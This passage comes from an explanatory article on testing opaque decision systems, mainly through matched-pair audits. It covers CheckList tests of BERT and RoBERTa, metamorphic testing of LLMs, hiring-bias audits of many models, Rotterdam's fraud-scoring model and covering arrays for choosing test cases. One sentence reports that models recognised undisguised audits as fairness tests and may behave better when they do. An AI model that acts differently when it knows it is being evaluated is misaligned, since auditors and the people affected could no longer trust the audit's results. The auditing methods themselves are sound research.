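| No change: replace one place name with another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| No change: replace one person's name with another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
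| One direction: adding "You are lame" must not make the text more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The quoted sentences are examples, and each row covers many similar ones.

In ordinary accuracy tests, BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified the sentiment of 91.5% and 93.9%, respectively, of film reviews that had been held back from training and contained some form of negation. But when a few neutral words separated the negation from the word it applied to, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the cases and RoBERTa 30.2%. The high accuracy scores were therefore poor evidence that the models could handle negation. RoBERTa also failed over 95% of the tests in which a negated neutral statement should stay neutral, but those failures are less damning because its training data had contained only positive and negative labels.

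One test shows how errors can be found without knowing the right answers. The task was to decide whether two questions on the website Quora were duplicates. The order of the questions doesn't affect whether they are duplicates, so swapping them should never change the answer. BERT's answer changed in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%. In each of those cases, one of the two answers must be wrong.

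CheckList also helped people find faults. The Microsoft team responsible for the commercial product, which already had extensive tests, spent about five hours with the method. They thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and discovered many bugs they had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software each had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task:

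| | No guidance | List of abilities | Abilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

These figures are averages over groups of six. The participants rated the severity of their own findings, but a new rater gave nearly identical totals. Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of abilities. The templates multiplied the number of cases but revealed few additional bugs. This suggests that people mainly needed help thinking of what to test.

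Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial products in November 2019, so the failure rates don't describe current models. The finding that a model with a good average score can still have basic faults remains relevant.

### Testing language models since CheckList

Other researchers soon adapted the method. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists versions for machine translation, hate speech detection, clinical text and twelve types of language, as well as tools that use language models to write the tests. It also notes that good CheckList templates are complicated to design and that the method does not easily capture how different abilities interact.

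Cho and colleagues ran the largest metamorphic testing experiment among these works. They collected 191 expected relations from earlier papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. The experiment used about 561,000 test groups, each consisting of a source input and its follow-ups. On average, the outputs violated the relation 18% of the time.

Because the source inputs came from datasets with known answers, Cho and colleagues could check what the method catches and misses:

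| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The models gave a wrong source answer in about 37% of the groups, but the relation still held in most of those. A model that gets a text wrong often gets its paraphrase wrong in the same way. Checking only against the known answers would have missed the 11%, because the source answer was right and the error was probably in the follow-up.

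The false alarms are a bigger problem. When Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. Often the change to the input had altered its meaning. One automatic misspelling turned "capital", in a question about Chile, into "apitpul", so failing to answer that question would not be a fault. In other cases, the program that compared the outputs treated two answers as different when only their wording differed. These problems can arise in loan systems that read letters or write assessments, but not in ones that take in numbers and return approvals or refusals.

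Using a second language model to compare open-ended outputs is convenient but introduces errors of its own. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) lists several, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order of the answers. The paper recommends using such a model only alongside fixed checks, human judgement and repeated runs.

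Testers can also base their expectations on what developers publish about their own models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a framework called LEST that does this with safety claims. It first selects the claims that can be checked by submitting prompts. It then matches each claim with prompts that should bring out the claimed behaviour, varies the prompts, and checks for outputs that contradict the claim. A separate step determines whether refusing to answer would be the right response. Outsiders can fairly test a model against these claims because its developer chose them.

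### From a changed output to dependence

When a tester changes the first applicant's area from B to A and keeps everything else the same, the loan system's decision changes to approval. The decision therefore depends on the area in her case, because a system that ignored the area would have made the same decision both times.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that information flows from one part of a system's input to its output exactly when changing that part, with the other inputs held fixed, can have a causal effect on the output. Security researchers had studied such flows mostly by reading a program's code. The proof lets people who cannot see the code study them by experiment.

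How much a tester can infer from the result depends on how well they control the inputs. Suppose the lender secretly looks up a neighbourhood risk score for each address. Changing the applicant's address then also changes that score, so the result shows that her address matters, but perhaps not in the way the tester assumed. Tschantz and colleagues prove that when analysts cannot see the program, control few of its inputs and have a limited view of its behaviour, no method can detect with certainty that an input affects the output. They therefore recommend statistical tests.

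Chance can also change an output. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen even when the model is set to always choose its most probable next word. Tschantz and colleagues describe an experiment on Google's advertisements that accounted for such noise by using one invented profile twice and a second profile once. The difference between the two identical profiles measured how much the advertisements varied when the profile stayed the same, and the researchers attributed only larger differences to the change of profile. They found that a profile of a gay man got many more advertisements for nursing schools. This connection was unexpected, and the experiment did not explain it.

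Cho and colleagues tested whether violations were due to chance by running each one nine more times. Of the 99,099 groups that had failed once, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not a major concern. That seems reasonable for a failure rate over hundreds of thousands of tests, but less so for a single applicant's result. Over a third of the violations appeared in at most half the runs, so a tester who wants to draw a conclusion about one person's case should run both versions of it several times.

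A changed output does not reveal the mechanism. Imagine a different loan system that simply takes ten points from everyone in area B:

$$S = I + 2Y - 10B$$

It also scores the first applicant 54 in area B and 64 in area A, so the test result is the same under both rules. The two rules give different results for the second applicant, who has a permanent contract. If he moves to area B, the simpler rule gives him 54 and refuses him, while the true rule leaves him at 64. The first applicant's result therefore doesn't show that area matters for the second. It also doesn't show which part of the system responded to the area, which could be the learned model or a rule the lender added later.

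An unchanged output is even weaker evidence. If the first applicant earned €80,000, she would score 84 in area B and 94 in area A, and would get the loan either way. Living in area B would still lower her score by ten points, but someone who sees only the decisions would not notice.

### When two facts matter only together

Testers often change one fact at a time, because any difference in the output is then easy to attribute. This can miss a penalty that applies only to a combination of facts. Starting from the second applicant, the loan system gives these results:

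| Area | Contract | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | permanent | 64 | approved |
| B | permanent | 64 | approved |
| A | temporary | 64 | approved |
| B | temporary | 54 | refused |

Changing only the area or only the contract does not affect this applicant's result. The score also stays at 64 in both tests, so grey-box access to the scores would not reveal the penalty. The penalty appears only when the tester changes both facts together. A tester who changed each one separately and reported that neither affects this applicant's result would have described both tests accurately but missed the penalty.

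Changing one detail at a time does reveal the penalty if the test starts from the first applicant, who lives in area B and has a temporary contract. Changing either the area or the contract alone turns the refusal into an approval. Whether this method finds the penalty therefore depends on the starting case, and refused applicants can be good starting cases for finding out what counts against people.

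Even all four decisions together do not establish which rule the system uses. Suppose the system instead deducted three points for area B and, separately, three for a temporary contract. The four scores would be 64, 61, 61 and 58, and the decisions would be the same. The two facts would not interact in that system, but neither penalty alone would be large enough to change the decision. Testing the first applicant with an income of €54,000 would distinguish the two rules. The applicant scores 58 under the true rule and is refused, but would score 62 under the alternative and be approved.

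Real models have combined effects too. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a version of BERT trained to answer questions about a text short statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. When the doctor was a woman, the model wrongly named the man 89.1% of the time. When the doctor was a man, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time. The pattern reversed when "secretary" replaced "doctor", with an error rate of 4.0% when the secretary was a woman and 60.5% when the secretary was a man. Someone who tested only one job would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how gender affects the model's answers. Testers can't try every combination of facts about an applicant, so they need test sets that catch interactions with a manageable number of cases.

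### Which judgements scenario tests help with

Scenario testing partly compensates for opacity because it can reveal some of the grounds for a decision without anyone having to follow the calculation. It works whether the owner keeps the system secret or the model is too complicated for anyone to understand, as long as someone is allowed to submit cases. Das Informatik-Magazin's *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026) treats tests and audits as central tools for judging complex AI systems.

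A scenario test helps most when someone wants to know whether a decision rested on forbidden grounds. The applicant in area B can complain about her refusal by showing that the same application from area A would have succeeded, without knowing the whole formula. The lender could reply that area is a proxy for a legitimate factor, but it would then have to name that factor and give evidence. The test is less useful to an applicant whose refusal depended on a proxy that nobody thought to vary, such as the branch where she applied.

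Scenario tests also help people judge how a system will handle unfamiliar cases, because they can invent and test those cases before the system's mistakes harm anyone. Doctors could have given the pneumonia model two hypothetical patients, identical except that one had asthma, and seen it predict a lower risk for that one. They would still have needed to know enough medicine to find this alarming.

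Scenario tests are less useful for judging whether a particular output is correct. If two outputs violate a relation that should hold between them, at least one is wrong, and comparing an output with a known minimum result can reveal an obvious mistake. But most applicants fall between the clear cases, where no one can say what the right decision is, and a system can be wrong about them even when its outputs are consistent.

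Tests are least informative about who is responsible for an error, though they can sometimes rule out a cause. When the postcode system refused the applicant with €65,000, a clerk may have mistyped her income. If the system refuses her again when the case is rerun with the correct figure, then fixing the typing would not have changed the result. But the test cannot show whether the engineer's choice of inputs or the pattern in the old loans was to blame. Someone has to examine the lender's files to determine that.

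## Matched pairs: changing one fact about a case

Changing the first loan applicant's area from B to A turned her refusal into an approval. That is enough for her to complain, but an auditor has to say how the system treats applicants in general. Auditors usually do this by building many matched pairs, each made of two scenarios that differ in only one feature, and counting how often the system decides the two differently.

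### Job applications under invented names

Social scientists developed the method to study people. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, some under names common among white Americans and others under names common among black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. It also describes a much larger experiment from 2022, in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of America's biggest companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

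These experimenters did not need to know which applicants deserved a callback, only that a name should make no difference. The same reasoning applies to software, and the test is easier to run. An auditor can submit two copies of a CV that differ only in the name, because a model that handles each request separately will not be affected by the first copy when it processes the second. An employer who received both would become suspicious.

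### Building the pairs

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested eight language models that are now out of date, but their design is still a good illustration. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a recorded interview. They first compared one model's ratings of the real applicants by race and gender. Some groups were rated higher, but they could have been better qualified, an explanation that matched copies rule out.

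An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose the base cases. Real files are preferable if the auditor can get them, because they contain the untidy detail that the system will meet in use.
2. Make copies that differ in one signal. Gaebler and colleagues made eight copies of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns.
3. Balance the order. If the system compares several candidates in one request, each kind of copy should appear in each position equally often.
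4. Run everything several times, including the unchanged files, to learn how much the output varies by itself.
5. Compare the copies within each pair, and only then average over the pairs.

The second step is hard because other details in an application, such as a husband or a college that admits mainly black students, could contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues removed such details and gave every copy a college from the same list of three Texas universities. They then asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time, so the models could infer both from the altered applications.

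Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a language model used to write the copies may change how qualified the candidate seems as well as the demographic signal. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, first generate a CV that gives no hint of identity, then add the signal in a separate step. Swapping names with search-and-replace avoids the problem altogether.

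The eight models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. Gaebler and colleagues then varied the request to one model, GPT-3.5. They reworded it by translating it into a foreign language and back, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time.

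### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the system answers yes or no. For pair $i$, let $y_i^W$ be 1 if it accepts the copy with the white-sounding name and 0 if it doesn't, and define $y_i^B$ in the same way for the black-sounding name. With $n$ pairs, the estimated gap is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^W - y_i^B\right) = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs in which the system accepts only the white-named copy and $c$ is the number in which it accepts only the black-named one. Pairs that get the same decision twice add nothing to the sum.

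For example, an auditor runs 200 pairs. The system accepts only the white-named copy in 12 of them and only the black-named copy in 4, so the gap is 8/200, or 4 percentage points. This could be luck. If names had no systematic effect, each of the 16 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, makes the same comparison with a formula:

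$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about one audit in twenty. The value here is 49/16, or about 3.1, so the evidence falls short of the usual standard. With 2,000 pairs, if those with different outcomes split 120 to 40, the gap would still be 4 points but the value would be 39, and chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation.

The loan system shows how such an average can hide differences between groups. Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 applicants twice, once from area A and once from area B. Two hundred have temporary contracts, and 50 of those would score at least 60 but less than 70 without the penalty. These 50 get the loan in area A and a refusal in area B, and nobody else's decision changes. The auditor correctly reports an overall gap of 5 percentage points. But the gap is 25 points among people with temporary contracts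 and zero among everyone else, because the penalty applies only to applicants who have a temporary contract and live in area B. An auditor whose sample contained only permanent staff would find no gap. Breaking down the results by the other facts in the files is therefore worthwhile.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs each

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these hiring audits. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. The models had to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

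In this table a positive gap favours white-sounding names and a negative one favours black-sounding names.

| Model | Said yes (%) | Only white-named accepted | Only black-named accepted | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
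| GPT-oss-120b | 13 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58 | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
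| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white-sounding names. Of the other thirteen models, all from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though the results for Gemini and Grok were not significant after correcting for testing fourteen models at once. The remaining four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

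Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods pushed the models away from the biases in their original data and then towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and only one model represents the older generation. They also argue that a gap in either direction is a failure of equal treatment, which seems right.

Pairing makes the smaller gaps detectable. If Gao and colleagues had shown Gemma two separate groups of 24,024 unrelated candidates, differences in candidate quality would have made the estimate uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, and a gap of 0.67 points would have been indistinguishable from zero. With pairs, the uncertainty is only 0.2 points.

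GPT-oss-120b has almost no average gap, but it gave the two candidates in a pair different answers 11.7% of the time, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Either names affected its answers more often, even though it looks fairer on average, or its answers vary from run to run. Gao and colleagues cannot tell which, because they ran each candidate only once. They assumed that their settings made the answers repeatable, which isn't guaranteed.

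### What a name signals

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* that a name can suggest nationality, social class or age as well as race. Gaebler and colleagues showed that their models could infer race from the names, but they did not show that the models inferred only race.

One way to separate these signals is to state the attribute outright. Ul Haq and colleagues took 572 real CVs and added one line at the top giving either a name or an explicit attribute such as gender. One of the models they tested, JEV, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. JEV gave almost the same score whether the line stated that the candidate was Asian or white, but an Asian name scored 0.11 points lower than a white name on a 100-point scale. Such a small difference hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that a name and a stated ethnicity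 are not interchangeable.

So a gap between names proves that the system responds to names, but calling the gap racial requires further evidence. An applicant who loses a job because her name sounds working-class still has a good complaint, but it is about class rather than race. It helps to use many names for each group and to check that the result holds when any one name is removed. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names per group for each CV comparison and concede that their results may partly depend on the choice.

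Information about race can also reach the system without a name. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a screening tool that would pass every name test because it deletes names and pronouns before rating applicants. But when they removed these details and other obvious clues from their own files, a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately, perhaps from earlier jobs or turns of phrase. They therefore say that passing a name test gives only limited assurance. In the loan system, changing an applicant's name never affects the decision, but the penalty for area B could still fall mostly on one ethnic group if that group mostly lives there.

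### The question and the order of the candidates

An auditor can find opposite biases in the same models by asking different questions about the same CVs. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, all now old, on 120 CVs under male and female names. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. But when asked how much to pay, most of the models offered women less.

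The form of the answer matters too, because a yes or no discards a lot of information. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this by building CVs for 14 Indian jobs and removing the evidence for three required qualifications. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but when it could only answer "shortlist" or "reject", it still shortlisted the weakened CV every time. Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores fell for every job, but it shortlisted the weakened CVs less often in only 14% of the jobs.

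If a yes-or-no answer stays the same when a candidate lacks three qualifications, it can easily stay the same despite a small penalty for a name. The audit by Gao and colleagues has this weakness. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, and many of them may have been so far above its threshold that changing the name could not have changed the decision. The score can be more informative, even if the employer will see only the decision, but a change in the score that never alters a decision may do the candidate little harm.

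When a model compares candidates, their order can affect its choice more than their merits. Roy and colleagues showed four models a stronger and a weaker CV side by side. All four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually picked the weaker one. If an auditor compares two copies of a CV that differ only in the candidate's name, and always lists the copy with the white-sounding name first, this order effect could be mistaken for racial bias or could cancel out a real bias.

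Variation between runs can cause the same mistake. Ul Haq and colleagues had each model score the unchanged CVs seven times and choose the best five for each job. In an average run, 29.6% of the CVs on GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlist dropped out of the top five, as did 18.3% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. When a name or a demographic attribute was added, between 24.5% and 50.0% of GPT-6 Luna's shortlisted candidates dropped out, and between 3.7% and 14.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Most of this disruption looks like noise when compared with the repeated runs, though it could include a real bias. Without those runs, the figures would look like alarming evidence of discrimination.

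Repeatable answers do not solve the problem either. Ul Haq and colleagues found that a model called Laya gave exactly the same scores on every run but was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Almost any added line lowered candidates in its rankings, whichever group the line suggested, so comparing an edited CV with the original would have made Laya look biased against every group. Auditors should therefore edit both copies in a pair and compare them with each other.

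### Testing the audit itself

Some researchers suspected that audits of language models contradict each other because they ask questions in different formats. A 2026 study by Martin Lukk had found that the same models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when they ranked requests side by side. The disparities were several times larger when Lukk disguised the test.

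Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, and one each from OpenAI and Google. They combined 12 applications in each area with 40 pairs of first and last names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in groups of four.

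When the four applications in the ranking test were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as equal every time. They did the same whenever only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show whether race affects the rankings. To hide the comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed stronger and weaker applications and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single request then contained a matched pair, but averaging over many requests still isolated the effect of the names.

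These are the results for black-sounding names compared with white-sounding ones in hiring, where a positive number favours the black-sounding names:

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Disguised ranking of four | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons, across four groups, three areas and three formats, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The small advantage in ratings may be real, since it is in the same direction as Lukk's result and about half the size.

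A null result is informative only to the extent that the test could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably detect smaller ones. After seeing the first results, they also collected 12,000 more ranked job applications, which let them rule out a hiring penalty against black-sounding names larger than 0.052 positions. That limit is below the largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study, 0.067. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

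Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same measure. Roy and colleagues found the opposite, with later candidates doing better, so an auditor cannot correct for order by assuming that one position always helps. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit verdicts reflect how the audit is constructed more than demographic bias. This somewhat overstates their evidence, because the difference between the order and demographic effects could be zero.

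Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error of their own. One rewording of the instructions seemed to make the models rate black-named candidates 0.32 lower. But the schedule that assigned names to applications had paired the black-sounding names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for the ones with white-sounding names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01. Even researchers who specialise in matched comparisons can make this mistake, so any audit report ought to show that the groups it compares were assigned equally strong cases.

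When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the undisguised rankings as fairness tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. A model may therefore behave better because it recognises an audit, and a matched pair alone cannot rule this out.

### Why published audits disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran list some earlier audits that found models favoured women and minorities, and others that found models penalised minority applicants. Researchers in both groups showed the models one application at a time, but the audits used different models, CVs, names and questions, so comparing their results cannot isolate the cause of the disagreement.

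The age of the model explains part of the difference between the audits, but probably not all of it. Gao and colleagues changed only the model and got gaps from +2.12 to −3.01 points, so models clearly differ. But GPT-3.5 favoured white and male candidates in their audit, and minority and female candidates in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues. Gao and colleagues date their version to May 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, so an update may have changed its behaviour. The tasks also differed, since Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision on a short invented profile, while Gaebler and colleagues asked for a rating of a real teacher's application, complete with interview answers.

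Vohra and Ravikiran's test makes a change of format seem a weaker explanation, at least for hiring. Their pipeline reproduced the direction of both of Lukk's results when they used his original charity requests, though the estimates were too uncertain to confirm them. They suspect that something in those materials produces the effect, but don't know what. Both recent hiring audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it clearly favoured black-sounding names in yes-or-no decisions, while Vohra and Ravikiran found only a slight advantage for those names in its ratings, which could have been zero.

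An audit result therefore applies only to the model, task and materials tested. An employer cannot learn from any of these papers whether its own screening tool is biased. Roy and colleagues recommend testing the model and the decision rule together on the jobs in question. Vohra and Ravikiran would add several answer formats and a planted disparity, to show what size of bias the audit would have caught.

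### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

Matched pairs can also vary facts other than names and test systems other than language models. From 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud, and officials investigated people with the highest scores. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes inputs that included recipients' mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. According to *rotterdam risk scores*, a web page about the system, the model used gradient-boosted decision trees. These add up the results of many small flowcharts, so the effect of one input can depend on several others.

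The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an examination of the system in 2023. They had far more than black-box access, but getting it took about two years. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model file, after a year of negotiation, according to The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023). The reporters got the training data by luck, because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts.

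The reporters used these materials to rebuild the scoring system. Anyone with a working copy can enter an invented person, change one answer and compare the two scores, as often as they like and without affecting a real claimant. According to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the characteristics that affected the score included being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch. The reporters concluded that the system discriminated by gender and ethnicity.

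The evidence for these two conclusions is different. The reporters could change gender directly. Fluency in Dutch can stand in for ethnicity, but a pair matched on everything except fluency shows only that language affects the score. To show that this burdens particular ethnic groups, an auditor also needs to know how fluency varies between those groups in Rotterdam's population, which can't be learned by running more pairs through the model.

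Rotterdam had paused the system in 2021, after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city could have tested matched pairs at any time since 2017 without filing an information request, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

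## Choosing which scenarios to run

To test its fraud model with invented claimants, Rotterdam would have had to choose which ones to try. Ten yes-or-no facts about a claimant give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases, which is manageable if the system returns results quickly. Twenty facts give more than a million cases, and thirty give more than a billion. Free text allows too many cases to list. A ten-word sentence with 1,000 possible words in each position has $10^{30}$ versions, and nobody can say in advance which differences between them matter.

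Coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios, or feature combinations, that a test includes. It therefore depends on who defined the set. A lender that tests all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts has full coverage of that set, but has not tested the effect of an eleventh fact.

Testers can start from harms that people have experienced or fear, systematically cover combinations of features, generate many versions of one described situation, or choose each query based on the previous answer.

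### Known hazards and the people who meet them

Past problems are usually the easiest source of scenarios. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) lists three sources for automated driving: crash data, theoretical risk assessment, and developers' knowledge of the system. A lender can do roughly the same by reviewing complaints and appeals, considering who might be treated badly (such as people with irregular incomes), and asking its engineers which kinds of applicant were rare in the past loan data.

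Starting from a complaint and changing one fact at a time can work very well. With the first loan applicant's complaint, this method exposes the combined penalty, which more elaborate methods can miss.

People affected by a system may also know about harms that an auditor would not think to measure. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method of auditing but warns that figures for disparities between groups often miss the most important harms. It recommends combining these figures with other evidence, including affected users' experiences.

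Who takes part affects which scenarios get on the list. In May 2026, a United Nations working party on automated vehicles discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The draft rules already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed a decision on the definition.

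This approach finds only problems that somebody has noticed or imagined. Complaints also overrepresent wrongful refusals, because hardly anyone complains about getting a loan they should have been refused.

### Covering combinations

Software testers can cover combinations that nobody thought of by choosing cases that together include every combination of values for each pair of features. Ten yes-or-no features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, which makes 180 combinations. A single case contains 45 of them, one for each pair, but six well-chosen cases can contain all 180.

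To build the six, answer yes to all ten features in case 1. In each of the other five cases, answer yes to only some of them, so that every feature gets a yes in exactly two of the five and no two features get the same two. There are exactly ten ways to pick two cases out of five, one for each feature. Now take any two features:

- Both are yes in case 1.
- Both are no in at least one other case, because their yeses occupy at most four of the five.
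- Each is yes somewhere that the other is no, because their two cases are not the same.

A set of cases like this is called a covering array. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows one that covers every combination of three features out of ten in only 13 cases.

The case for stopping at pairs or triples is empirical. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei argue in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that most faults come from interactions between relatively few parameters. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* traces this to studies that NIST ran from 1999 to 2004, in which most software faults involved at most three parameters. But these studies covered software in general, where a fault often depends on a few conditions that a programmer wrote. A learned model can combine small contributions from dozens of inputs, so it is less clear that testing triples will be enough.

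Testers can also measure the coverage of cases they already have. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* notes that any set of tests covers some proportion of the combinations. Suppose a tester starts with an applicant for whom all ten answers are no and changes one answer at a time. Those 11 cases cover 135 of the 180 pair combinations, or 75%. The missing 45 are all the yes-yes combinations. Six cases from a covering array include them, but the results are harder to interpret because if the system refuses the applicant in case 1, any of the ten answers could be responsible.

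Covering a pair does not guarantee finding a fault that involves it. Suppose a tester varies the area, the contract, the income (€50,000 or €80,000) and seven facts that the loan system ignores, such as whether the applicant has children. Every applicant has spent seven years at the same address. One valid six-case array gives these results:

| Case | Area | Contract | Income | Score | Decision |
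|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | temporary | €80,000 | 84 | approved |
| 2 | B | permanent | €80,000 | 94 | approved |
| 3 | B | permanent | €50,000 | 64 | approved |
| 4 | A | temporary | €50,000 | 64 | approved |
| 5 | A | temporary | €50,000 | 64 | approved |
| 6 | A | permanent | €80,000 | 94 | approved |

Cases 4 and 5 differ in the ignored facts. The six cases cover every pair of values, and the tester sees six approvals. Area B and a temporary contract occur together only in case 1, where the income is high enough to offset the ten-point penalty.

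Covering triples would solve this problem, because one case would have to combine area B, a temporary contract and €50,000. It would score 54, and the system would refuse it. But if the tester also varied the time at the address between seven and 15 years, the only case with those three values might use 15 years at the address, score 70 and get the loan. The tester would then need to cover combinations of four values.

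Even testing every combination of values can miss a factor's effect on decisions if the values are poorly chosen. With incomes of €20,000 and €80,000 and seven years at the address, the low earners score 24 or 34 and the high earners 84 or 94. The tester could run all 1,024 cases and never see the area or the contract change a decision. To detect such effects, the tester needs cases close enough to the threshold for a penalty to change the outcome.

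### Families of driving situations

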